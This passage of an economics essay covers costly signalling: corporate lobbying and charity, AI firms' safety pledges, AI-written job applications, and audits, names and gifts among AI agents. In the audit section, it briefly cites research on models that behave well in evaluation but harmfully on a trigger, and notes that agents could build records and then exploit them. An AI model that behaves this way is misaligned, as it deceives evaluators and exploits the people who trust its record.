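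The signal becomes unreliable when the company has a lot to gain later. Once the period after the law matters more than 1.65 times as much as the period before it, a high-cost firm is tempted to bluff by adopting the clean process early. If the later period matters three times as much, one possible outcome is that the government tightens the law after about 55% of early adoptions, just often enough for a bluff to break even. Some high-cost firms then bluff, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

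Denicolò gives two examples. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked California to base its fuel standards on it. The industry association opposed the rules that the state introduced in 1992, and the industry became more concentrated under them. In the mid-1980s DuPont left an alliance of companies that made chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and began lobbying for tighter limits on these chemicals. It held patents on substitutes and gained market power when the limits took effect. Both cases fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which the companies wanted to harm their rivals and the regulators already knew that compliance was affordable.

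### Leniency for good companies

A good reputation might also help a company that has broken the law. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) covers 131 cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies settle almost all such cases by bargaining with prosecutors. The case records usually state the size of the bribes and often the revenue they brought in. When the revenue was missing, the researchers estimated it from the bribes. Similar offences should lead to similar penalties, so a difference in penalties may show the value of a good reputation.

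The researchers measured social responsibility with a commercial rating based on about 60 indicators. A company can gain a point, for example, by consistently giving more than 1.5% of its pre-tax earnings to charity. One extra point was associated with a penalty about 30% lower, a reduction of $6.6 million from the average penalty of $22 million.

Companies with high ratings might have committed milder offences. To address this, Hong and colleagues predicted each company's rating from the length of the legal code in the state where it had its headquarters, adjusted for population. They reasoned that state laws push companies towards responsible behaviour at home but don't affect how foreign subsidiaries bribe. With this method, the estimated reduction rose to 65%, or $14.3 million. This estimate depends heavily on that reasoning, which would fail if, for example, companies in states with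 long legal codes also had lawyers better at negotiating settlements.

The rating was not clearly related to the size of the bribes or the revenue from them. If it was also unrelated to other features of the offence, it was not a useful signal of how much punishment a company deserved. Hong and colleagues think that prosecutors gave well-regarded companies the benefit of the doubt, or expected juries to do so. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where people who admire someone for one thing assume that they are good at others. An earlier paper, *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015), put the average saving at $2 million and argued that a halo effect explained it better than conflicts of interest among prosecutors.

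Leniency on this scale would rarely cover the cost of the good works by itself. Suppose a company with pre-tax earnings of $1 billion gives away $15 million a year to gain a point. If its chance of facing a bribery case is 1% a year, the point saves it an average of $66,000 a year on the lower estimate and $143,000 on the higher. The company would need to gain far more from customers, staff or other regulators to recover the money. A prosecutor who read the research might also stop giving the discount, since it rewards companies for something unrelated to the offence.

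### Gifts that buy influence

Some corporate gifts benefit officials whose decisions affect the company. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examines donations by the charitable foundations of large American companies and estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees give to election campaigns each year, and equals 35% of federal lobbying spending.

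The pattern of grants supports this interpretation. Bertrand and colleagues found that a company's foundation gives more to charities in a congressional district after the district's representative joins a committee that matters to the company. They also found that a charity with a member of Congress on its board is four times as likely as similar charities to receive a grant.

A signal changes what the receiver believes, whereas influence works by giving the receiver something. Only signalling requires single crossing, without which good companies would be no more likely to give than bad ones. A polluter can gain influence by donating to a politician's favourite charity, because its money is as useful to the charity as anyone else's. The politician might feel obliged to return the favour even if the gift revealed nothing about the company.

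To tell a signal from a favour, a researcher could ask whether an equally expensive and visible gift would work if it did nothing for the official. A company's honesty doesn't change when a representative joins a committee, so a grant made at that moment reveals little about the company. Even if its executives want to impress the new committee member, a well-publicised gift to a hospital in another state should do that just as well, and the grants would not need to go to the representative's own district.

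Many gifts probably both signal a company's quality and buy influence. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Lauren Cohen and Umit Gurun that companies facing jury trials direct advertising and good works towards the places where the jurors are likely to live. Jurors may come to think better of the company, be grateful for a new playground, or both. The distinction hardly matters for the company's growth as long as the spending wins favour, but it matters for competition, because buying influence favours companies with the most money and the fewest scruples, and the best companies have no advantage in it.

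### Safety spending by AI companies

AI companies spend money on safety research, testing and restrictions that outsiders cannot fully evaluate. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how such spending could reveal what companies and governments intend, and distinguishes four classes of costly signal.

| Class | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
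|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it later | Research on models that are easier to interpret |

Reiter's *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025) traces the idea of tying one's hands to Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make threats credible by making it hard for themselves to back down. A company that ties its hands loses little if it keeps its word and a lot if it doesn't, so doing this can be an honest signal. Building a testing laboratory is a less informative signal, because the company pays for the laboratory whether or not it acts on the results. The laboratory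 distinguishes careful companies from careless ones only if careful companies get more use out of it.

Holding back a product is a more expensive signal, but often an ambiguous one. The CSET report cites Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model until a competitor had released a similar product. A company might do this to avoid starting a race or because its product wasn't ready. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a more elaborate case from April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected partners. The company gave up some sales, but it also told every potential customer that it had an exceptionally powerful model. CSET warns that companies and governments may see the cost of a signal differently, and that not every signal is intentional.

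### What makes a pledge costly to break

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. According to a December 2026 Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

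All six made the same promise, so it is a pooling outcome and doesn't show which of them is most careful. Differences may appear in how they carry it out. A company could give its auditor access to unreleased models, let the auditor publish criticism and agree not to dismiss it for doing so. This would carry little risk for a company with nothing to hide and much more for one with something to hide. A company could also hire a friendly firm and show it very little. Because the deadline for hiring comes before the standards, the companies can choose their auditors without knowing exactly what the auditors will have to check.

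A new safety team is a weak commitment because its salaries are an instalment cost, which the company can stop paying by closing the team. A company that already employs hundreds of safety researchers can also meet the requirement at almost no extra cost. It may hope that the minimum standards will be strict enough to burden its rivals, in which case its support for regulation would resemble Arco's.

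A pledge restrains a company only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping tests it had promised, and an auditor would notice one time in five. The penalty would have to be more than $250 million. The accord is voluntary, so a penalty would have to come mainly from outside it, such as lost contracts, angry customers or a legal claim that the company deceived the public. Legal claims make specific promises more believable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less or to use words that no court could enforce.

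Anthropic changed a safety pledge when it became difficult to keep. The Next Web reports that in 2026 the company replaced it with a pledge to match its competitors' safety efforts but not exceed them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer seemed sensible if competitors were racing ahead. The original pledge was not very binding, because Anthropic had written it and could rewrite it. The new one is easier to keep, but outsiders learn less from it because any company willing to do what others do could make the same promise.

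Anthropic kept another commitment by refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Days after the change to the safety pledge, the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. The refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about those uses, since backing down would have been easier. But the Pentagon wanted a supplier without such limits, so a more convincing signal would have made Anthropic less attractive to it.

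### Why the American cases do not settle the question

Anthropic's dealings with the government since then offer mixed evidence on whether safety spending earns goodwill. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of a shift towards ad hoc government control. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before release. Three days later, a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

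The Federal Trade Commission is also conducting a consumer protection inquiry and has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

Anthropic's heavy spending on safety may have helped it even if the government treated it worse than its rivals. Its models may have attracted attention because they were unusually capable, and a less careful company with the same models might have fared worse. Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the Pentagon that had little to do with how much it spent on testing. Nobody can observe how the government would have treated Anthropic if it had spent less but had the same models and the same dispute.

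Safety spending can also make a company look more dangerous. A company that searches hard for failures and publishes them gives investigators more to ask about than one that doesn't look. If regulators compare companies by their number of known incidents, honest reporting will harm careful companies more than careless ones, which is the opposite of what single crossing requires.

The restoration of the models is no clearer as evidence of goodwill. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the administration accepted the release of Fable 5 only after long negotiations, in which Anthropic demonstrated the software that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. On this account, officials inspected what the safeguards could do rather than inferring the company's quality from how much it had spent.

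Hong and colleagues could estimate the value of a good reputation because they had 131 cases under the same law, most with records of how much revenue the bribes had brought in. American officials have handled only a few comparable disputes over advanced AI models, under rules that changed within the same week.

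## What happens when AI makes a signal cheap to produce

American officials could inspect Anthropic's safeguards before accepting a release, but an employer with fifty applications for a small job has to rely mainly on what the applicants write. Until recently, a letter that answered the job advertisement point by point took time to write, so it was some evidence that the applicant was capable and interested. AI tools now write such letters in seconds. Job applications are a good place to study the consequences because online platforms record the letters, bids and hires.

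### A lower cost or a smaller gap

In this version of the earlier two-type example, the types are strong and weak applicants, and the signal is how much an applicant tailors a letter. Being judged good is still worth 100. The table shows what happens when an AI tool changes the costs of tailoring.

| Effect of the tool | Cost per unit, strong applicant | Cost per unit, weak applicant | Units needed to deter the weak | What the strong applicant spends |
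|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Halves both costs | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Helps the weak more | 0.5 | 0.6 | 167 | 83 |
| Makes the costs equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | No amount works | – |

If the tool halves the cost of a letter for both strong and weak applicants, letters become twice as elaborate and nothing else changes. The harder exam discussed earlier had the reverse effect, lowering marks without changing effort. If the tool helps weak applicants more, a strong applicant can still stand out, but the waste ratio rises from 50% to 83%. She might then prefer that nobody wrote letters, because if half of applicants are strong and employers treated everyone as average, she would keep 50 instead of 17. If the tool makes the costs equal, employers can no longer use letters to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

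Real letters are also limited, because they can't respond to more than what is in the advertisement. If a letter could contain at most 80 units, even halving both costs would end separation, because a weak applicant would spend 80 to gain 100.

*Performance Manipulation* (2026) models tests of routine work and reaches the same result. Once AI can do most of the task, the difference in cost between candidates disappears and they all look alike. The paper proposes testing creative work, where skill still makes a difference, but this will work only until AI can do that too.

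### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers send a bid with a short written proposal. In April 2023 the platform added a button that wrote the proposal automatically. Employers could not see who had used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the platform's coding jobs. They used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put more effort into a proposal wrote more tailored ones and were also more likely to complete the job.

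Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish. Among proposals written with the button, the more tailored ones had taken less effort to write.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because employers could no longer recognise good workers, and partly because good workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when bidders competed mainly on price.

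Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation, but total surplus fell by only 1%, because workers saved the time they used to spend on writing and the less able workers who replaced better ones were cheaper. Employers gained slightly. The signal's failure therefore hurt good senders far more than the market as a whole, and good senders can't expect receivers to pay to repair it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the AI cover-letter button using data on 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They could compare workers with and without access because only certain paid plans included the button. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post.

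Using the button raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Weaker writers gained most, as in the third row of the table. A worker whose tailoring had been one standard deviation above average gained less than half as much from access as an average worker.

The link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer starting a private conversation with a bidder) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for letters written without it. Some workers who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't tell who had written their own letters, so people who still did got less for the effort. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than new employers did.

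Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch. This doesn't contradict the simulation, which removed the signal completely and let the market settle. In the real market, letters kept about half their influence on callbacks.

### Letters that recruiters liked better

Two experiments in the Netherlands tested application letters for full-time jobs. *Labor Market Signals* reports the first, in which Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students write to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers let a random group use ChatGPT and blocked it for the others. Recruiters from the four companies then graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

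The recruiters graded the letters from the ChatGPT group more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview applicants from that group. ChatGPT had improved the standard parts of the letters, such as introductions and conclusions, and recruiters cared more about the applicant's motivation. Students repeatedly asked for help with the motivation part but benefited little. However, they used GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2024, and current models write much better, so ChatGPT may already be able to improve that part too.

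In the second experiment, 401 recruiters evaluated some of the same letters. Those asked to guess which were written with ChatGPT did no better than chance. Other recruiters, who knew which letters these were, gave higher grades to the best letters written without it and were more likely to invite their writers. Reliable disclosure would thus restore part of the signal's value to the best writers, but applicants have no reason to disclose that they used ChatGPT, and recruiters can't detect it.

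Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate the resulting loss of efficiency in matching workers to firms at up to 0.8%. This is close to the 1% loss of surplus in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, although the two models measure different things.

### When AI sharpens a signal

AI does not always help the weakest senders most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. Whether AI makes the pitch more or less informative depends on the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more.

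Suppose an expert's pitch would score 6 without AI and a novice's would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's score and 2 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 2 to 1 and random variation hides it more easily. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's score and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 4 and evaluators can tell the two apart more easily. In principle, this could also happen if AI helped novices so much that they scored well above experts, since a lower score would then be a sign of expertise.

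Cowgill and colleagues tested this with 343 people who wrote job applications or pitches for start-ups. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Then 801 evaluators with experience in hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be an expert. The evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT.

ChatGPT made the pitches better on average and more alike, and it increased evaluators' errors by 4–9%. Evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were experts, but they didn't think that more writers were experts. They became less certain in these judgments, though the rise in their average squared error was too small to distinguish from chance unless the researchers used logarithms.

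The covariance was negative for writers from English-speaking countries and positive for writers from other countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with weak English needs to know a field's vocabulary to get good results from ChatGPT. ChatGPT helped evaluators recognise the experts among writers from non-English-speaking countries, according to one of the two accuracy measures. The pattern could easily change as models improve, because experts have less of an advantage when a model needs less guidance.

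The design of the task also matters. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode named after the paper, Cowgill told Benzell and Fradkin that many tests have a maximum score that good candidates already nearly reach. On such tests, AI can help only weaker candidates. A task with no practical upper limit, such as an open-ended analysis of a dataset, lets experts gain more from AI than novices can.

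### When weak workers can buy the signal

In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers at the start of their careers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers can't tell it from work the workers did themselves. Workers also build skill when they do the work themselves, but not when they buy it.

In the two-type example, suppose workers can buy AI-produced units of signal for 1.25 each. A weak worker who had to spend 2 on each unit would now rather buy them, so it takes 80 units to deter her instead of 50. A strong worker can still produce a unit for 1, so she has no reason to buy. But because of AI, she now has to produce 80 units by hand, 60% more than before.

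If the price falls to 0.5, both workers prefer to buy. The requirement rises to 200 units, and the strong worker would have to spend 100 to prove herself. That is the entire value of being recognised, so she would be no better off than if employers took her for a weak worker.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren obtain these results with a continuous range of abilities, where weaker workers actually make purchases to distinguish themselves from those just below them. In the outcome they focus on, employers still learn everyone's ability. Unless AI is very cheap, the top workers buy nothing and work harder than before. Those in the middle supplement their own work with purchases. When AI is cheap, the weakest buy their whole signal and build no skill.

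In education, where essays and problem sets have no market value, no worker gains from being able to buy them from AI, and any overall gain goes to the AI companies. Part of what workers pay is a transfer to those companies rather than a loss, like the markup on a luxury watch, whereas an hour of excess effort is wasted unless it builds skill. If the work is valuable in itself, as with software or translations, cheap enough AI leaves everyone better off.

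A small tax on AI output saves resources without reducing skill if it falls on essays that nobody needs and that workers would otherwise buy whole from an AI. In other cases, a tax pushes workers who already overwork to work even more. Watermarks that identify AI output would have similarly mixed effects even if they worked perfectly, which current ones don't.

### When the seller designs the tool

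Cetemen and Ozdenoren assume that AI companies compete and sell at the market price. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) instead models a provider that chooses how much the tool helps strong and weak applicants, and charges both a membership fee and a price for use. Applicants can also offer evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, but employers can provide only limited trial time.

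An AI provider can profit by improving its tool for weak applicants, which makes it easier for them to imitate strong ones. Strong applicants then have to submit better work to stand out, so they buy more AI assistance. Employers may still learn exactly who is strong, but everyone has spent more in the process. Vaccari shows that society can end up worse off than if the provider had kept the old tool.

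The provider may also prefer that employers learn nothing. In that case, weak applicants use the tool to match what strong applicants write by hand, and the provider charges them for the effort they save. It may sell each use below the cost of computing and make its money from membership fees. Competition among providers with the same tool removes the fees and restores full information. But if a tool is expensive to develop, a second company may not enter, because competition would leave it no profit to recover that money.

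More supervised testing seems the obvious answer. Suppose each hour of a supervised trial costs a weak applicant 10 and a strong one 3, and each unit of a letter costs them 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, as in the third row of the table. After a three-hour trial, the strong applicant needs a letter of 117 units instead of 167, and her total spending falls from 83 to 67. After a ten-hour trial, she needs no letter and spends 30.

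But each extra hour of testing also reduces how much AI assistance strong applicants need, which gives the provider a reason to look for other customers. Vaccari finds that raising the minimum amount of testing can lead the provider to stop serving strong applicants who want to stand out, and to redesign and reprice the tool for weak applicants who want to pass as strong. Employers then learn less about applicants even though they test them more. This happens only over a certain range of minimums, because enough testing deters weak applicants from imitating strong ones by itself.

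Both models are theoretical, and the evidence from Freelancer.com only partly supports them. Letters on the site became less informative, which is closer to Vaccari's pooling outcomes than to the outcome in which employers still learn everyone's ability. Cui and colleagues found that better writers spent longer editing the tool's drafts, and that more editing was associated with a higher chance of an offer. Some effort therefore still helped, but this does not show that the best workers now work harder than they did before AI.

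### What employers turn to instead

The replacement signal with the best evidence is a worker's track record. Cui and colleagues found that after the button arrived on Freelancer.com, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. The link between reputation and final offers didn't clearly change. Reputation may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could observe about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also favours established workers over newcomers, however good the newcomers are.

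Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 workers on another platform, Upwork, from 2021 to early 2026 and measured how well different parts of their profiles predicted the number of contracts they won. In the jobs most exposed to AI, the combined importance of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to unexposed jobs, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%.

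Siddiq and Zhang suggest that AI makes workers' output more similar, so clients care less about whom they hire. If that is right, some employers don't need to replace the failed signal, because the quality it revealed now matters less to them. The study uses profiles as they looked in March 2026, except for reputation, which it reconstructs for each quarter, so its estimate of how much self-descriptions matter is less reliable than its estimate for past work.

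There is also a theoretical reason to expect employers to rely more on applicants' records. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, consider applicants who differ in how easily they can polish an application, for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job. As these differences grow, the best hiring rule depends almost entirely on credentials and work history. Requiring a demanding letter then selects people who are good at producing letters, and it takes effort from everyone who writes one.

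Qian and Yu propose admitting applicants with strong records directly and asking only some of the others for written material, which could earn them a place. They also describe a model by Ashlagi and co-authors in which a fairly cheap intermediate test gives inexperienced applicants another chance. Both remedies are predictions about what employers should do rather than reports of what they have done.

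Supervised tests have more support, but the evidence is mostly about demand for them. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators said they would pay 6–9% more for a background check or market research when the writer had used ChatGPT, though they did not have to spend the money. Cetemen and Ozdenoren note that the accountancy body ACCA moved its exams to test centres, where these were available, from March 2026 because it was concerned about the security of remote exams. Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin expects more live interviews and tests, and suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest.

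A test can also drive away the people an employer most wants. In *Better Together* (2025), Hardy and co-authors randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different procedures. Requiring a recorded interview evaluated by an AI cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, and the most qualified were among the most likely to leave. They probably had other offers, which made the interview a greater burden for them than for weaker applicants, the opposite of single crossing. Letting applicants choose their evaluator may work better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites Jabarian and Reshidi's finding that stronger and weaker applicants choose differently between a human and an AI, so employers can learn about applicants from their choice.

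None of these studies shows employers turning to fees or burnt money as signals. Workers on Freelancer.com pay for membership, and the cheapest plan with the AI button costs $8.95 a month. Paying lets them place more bids, but it doesn't work as a signal because employers can't see which plan a bidder has.

A compulsory fee for each application could still discourage weak applicants. Before the button was introduced, about 0.6% of bids on the platform won the job. If a job brings in $100 of profit, a bidder with average chances would pay at most about 60 cents to apply. A strong bidder with a 2% chance would pay up to $2, and a weak one with a 0.2% chance would pay up to 20 cents. A $1 fee would therefore keep out the weak bidder but not the strong one. But this works only if employers can recognise strong bidders later in the process, for example in an interview. Otherwise strong and weak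 bidders have the same chance of winning, and the fee only reduces the number of applications.

Better AI makes a letter easier to write but doesn't lower a fee. A fee may select for wealth instead of ability, but it would still limit mass applications by software. At $1 a message, the AI agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment could not have afforded all the spam they sent.

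## Inspection, bonds and entry costs among AI agents

Employers who trusted application letters less gave more weight to track records, and evaluators said they would pay for background checks. Two decades earlier, Bostrom (2004) had suggested in *The Future of Human Evolution* that technologically advanced minds might also move away from display. He asked whether competition among minds that can copy themselves would eliminate activities that people value for their own sake, such as music, jokes and games. These activities might survive if they worked like the peacock's tail, by proving qualities that others can't see directly, but Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that they would.

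Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Auditors might inspect such a mind and certify its qualities for much less than it would spend on displaying them. If such minds still used displays, those displays might have no value in themselves, like the destruction of property at a potlatch.

The last point is about whether display would be worth having, which leaves open whether selection would favour it. AI agents that copy themselves have no mates to impress, but they still depend on customers, lenders and owners, whose choices determine which agents get the capital to run more copies. The argument therefore rests mainly on auditing.

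Bostrom observed that professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, although the Ugandan loan officers still gave some weight to looks when they couldn't check an applicant's figures. An audit is also an honest signal at little expense, because an honest client only has to open its books, while a liar would have to fool the auditor.

### What an audit can establish

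LLM agents have begun to hire one another, and they mostly have to rely on each other's claims about what they can do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) examines two protocols that connect agents, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Both let an agent list its skills and how to request them, but neither has a field for how often the agent performs them correctly. An agent can mislead buyers without lying, because language models are poor judges of their own competence. Errors also compound when agents subcontract. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

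The title compares the problem to George Akerlof's 1970 account of markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, or "lemons". Suppose reliable agents are right 92% of the time and careless ones 55%, and buyers pay £1 for each percentage point of expected reliability. If half the agents are reliable, buyers pay every agent £73.50. A reliable agent that spends £20 on checking its work is worse off than a careless one, so it stops checking. Once all the reliable agents stop, the price falls to £55. If buyers could recognise reliable agents, they would pay them £92, so spending £20 on checking would raise an agent's price by £37.

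Mittal proves that no advertisement can distinguish the two kinds of agent when claims are free and nobody verifies them. Honest advertising becomes possible once keeping up a false claim costs more than the £37 it brings in in this example. In a simulation, the share of agents that invested in reliability fell to nearly zero without checks, but settled at 58% when a false claim cost one and a half times what it gained. Mittal chose the reliability figures in advance and used no language models, so the simulation illustrates the proof but doesn't show how high the cost would have to be in a real market.

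A short test can screen out most careless agents. Suppose a buyer gives each agent 20 tasks with known answers and accepts those that get at least 16 right. If errors are independent, about 98% of the reliable agents and 2% of the careless ones pass.

Software is also easier to test than a person. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor must see about 30,000 tasks without one. A person who did ten tasks a day would need more than eight years, whereas a thousand copies of an agent could do 30 each. Many buyers can share the result. Mittal proposes that auditors publish signed transcripts so that anyone can repeat their tests. Auditors would also post a bond, which they would forfeit if a repeat showed that they had inflated the score.

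Testing covers only the cases someone tries, but a mathematical proof can cover every case within stated limits. A proof might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Such proofs apply to ordinary code, not to a language model's decisions. They could still reduce the need for trust if they covered the code around the model. For example, if a proof showed that a purchasing agent's payment software always released the money on delivery, a supplier would have less need to know whether the agent was honest.

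### What an audit misses

The owner of an AI system may keep the most useful evidence secret. If an auditor has to leave that evidence out of its report, outsiders can't repeat the inspection and have to trust the auditor's judgement. Mittal concedes that certificates lose their force in the same way when the tests are private.

An audit also goes out of date if the owner changes what the auditor tested. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe an agent as a collection of parts, including a model, instructions, tools and memory, any of which the owner can replace while keeping the agent's name. They propose tying the name cryptographically to the exact configuration, so that any change invalidates the agent's record until somebody tests the agent again. A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a statement without revealing anything else, could let the owner prove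 which configuration is running while keeping its details secret. However, an agent's memory may change with every job, so someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new test.

What an agent will do later is harder still to inspect. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models behaved well during evaluation but harmfully when they met a trigger in use. They also warn that an agent could build a good record in hours by completing many small jobs, then exploit that record in a large one. Even a borrower that intends to repay may find next year that default is more profitable, or its owner may give it new instructions. Better tests can't prevent this, so a lender worried about it needs a way to make default unprofitable.

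### Free names and the cost of being new

Even a good test can fail if an agent can retake it under another name. A careless agent passes the 20-task test about once in 53 attempts, which is no obstacle if it can register again for free. If each attempt costs £1, the careless agent spends an average of £53 per pass and the reliable agent about £1.02. The fee can therefore deter careless agents without deterring reliable ones, as a charge for job applications could, but it has to rise with the value of a pass. If a pass were good for ten jobs, each worth an extra £37 to a careless agent, the pass would be worth £370 and the fee would have to be about £7.

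Free names therefore bring back some of the costs that inspection was supposed to remove. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how large those costs are when people rely on reputation. In its model, members of a large group play a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each period. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

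Permanent names deter cheating because members can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated while still cooperating with everyone else. If new names are free, a cheat can return under a new one and look like any other newcomer. Members could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental keystroke would end cooperation for the whole group.

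Treating newcomers worse at first can deter cheating. A newcomer cooperates with established members even though they sometimes defect against it, and it gets better treatment once it has a record. A cheat that changed its name would have to go through this again. If a tenth of the members leave each period and newcomers replace them, established members have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers for this to work.

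Honest newcomers pay these dues too. Each defection costs the newcomer 2 and gives the established member 1, so the two together lose 1. If α is the share of members replaced each period, the group loses a fraction

α/(2 − α)

of what full cooperation would have produced. That is 0.5% if members stay for an average of 100 periods, 5% if they stay for ten, and 14% if they stay for four. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement based on reputation can do much better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. The loss would be greatest among AI agents that people create for one project and then discard.

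Dues for newcomers are already familiar in online trade. On eBay, sellers might wait for a newcomer's payment to clear before sending the goods, but ship to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a record had to send their cards first. An unknown AI agent might similarly have to do its first jobs cheaply or accept payment only after delivery.

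An entry fee would be simpler, and it needn't waste anything because it only transfers money. But one fee can't suit both rich and poor members. Suppose each member stays for ten periods and gains 10 in total from cooperation, cheating once brings in an extra 1, and £1 matters a hundred times as much to a poor member as to a rich one. A fee large enough to cancel a rich member's gain from cheating would cost a poor member 100, ten times the total gain from cooperation. AI agents with very unequal capital would have the same problem.

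Friedman and Resnick proposed a name that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Members then distrust anyone without such a name, and newcomers with one can expect good treatment from the start. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company behind them, because one owner can run thousands of copies.

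### Gifts that nobody can use

An established member can collect dues because its record distinguishes it from newcomers. If neither partner has a record, both may have to give up something of value to show that they plan to stay. In *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, Carmichael and Macleod (1997) used an evolutionary model to show that a custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust, even if the gifts have little practical use.

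Corbett (2008) simulated this idea in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, using agents that followed fixed strategies. "Clubbies" give a gift and cooperate if they receive a large enough gift. "Parasites" give a gift, cheat, and look for a new partner.

Suppose cooperation earns each partner 4 a period and lasts ten periods on average, while a parasite takes 10 in the first period and leaves for a new partner. Without gifts, the parasite earns 10 a period and the honest agent only 4. Now suppose each partner must begin by giving a gift that costs the giver 7 and is useless to the recipient. The parasite gives one every period and nets 3 a period. The honest agent gives one every ten periods on average and nets 3.3, so honesty becomes the better strategy.

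If the gifts were worth 7 to their recipients, the parasite would get back as much as it gave each time and could start a new relationship without a net loss. A gift worth half its price could still deter parasites, but it would have to cost 14 to cause the same loss of 7. The gift must also be hard to reuse. A parasite could pass a gold coin on to its next victim, but not a bunch of wilted flowers. AI agents could meet both conditions by solving pointless puzzles that use up computing time.

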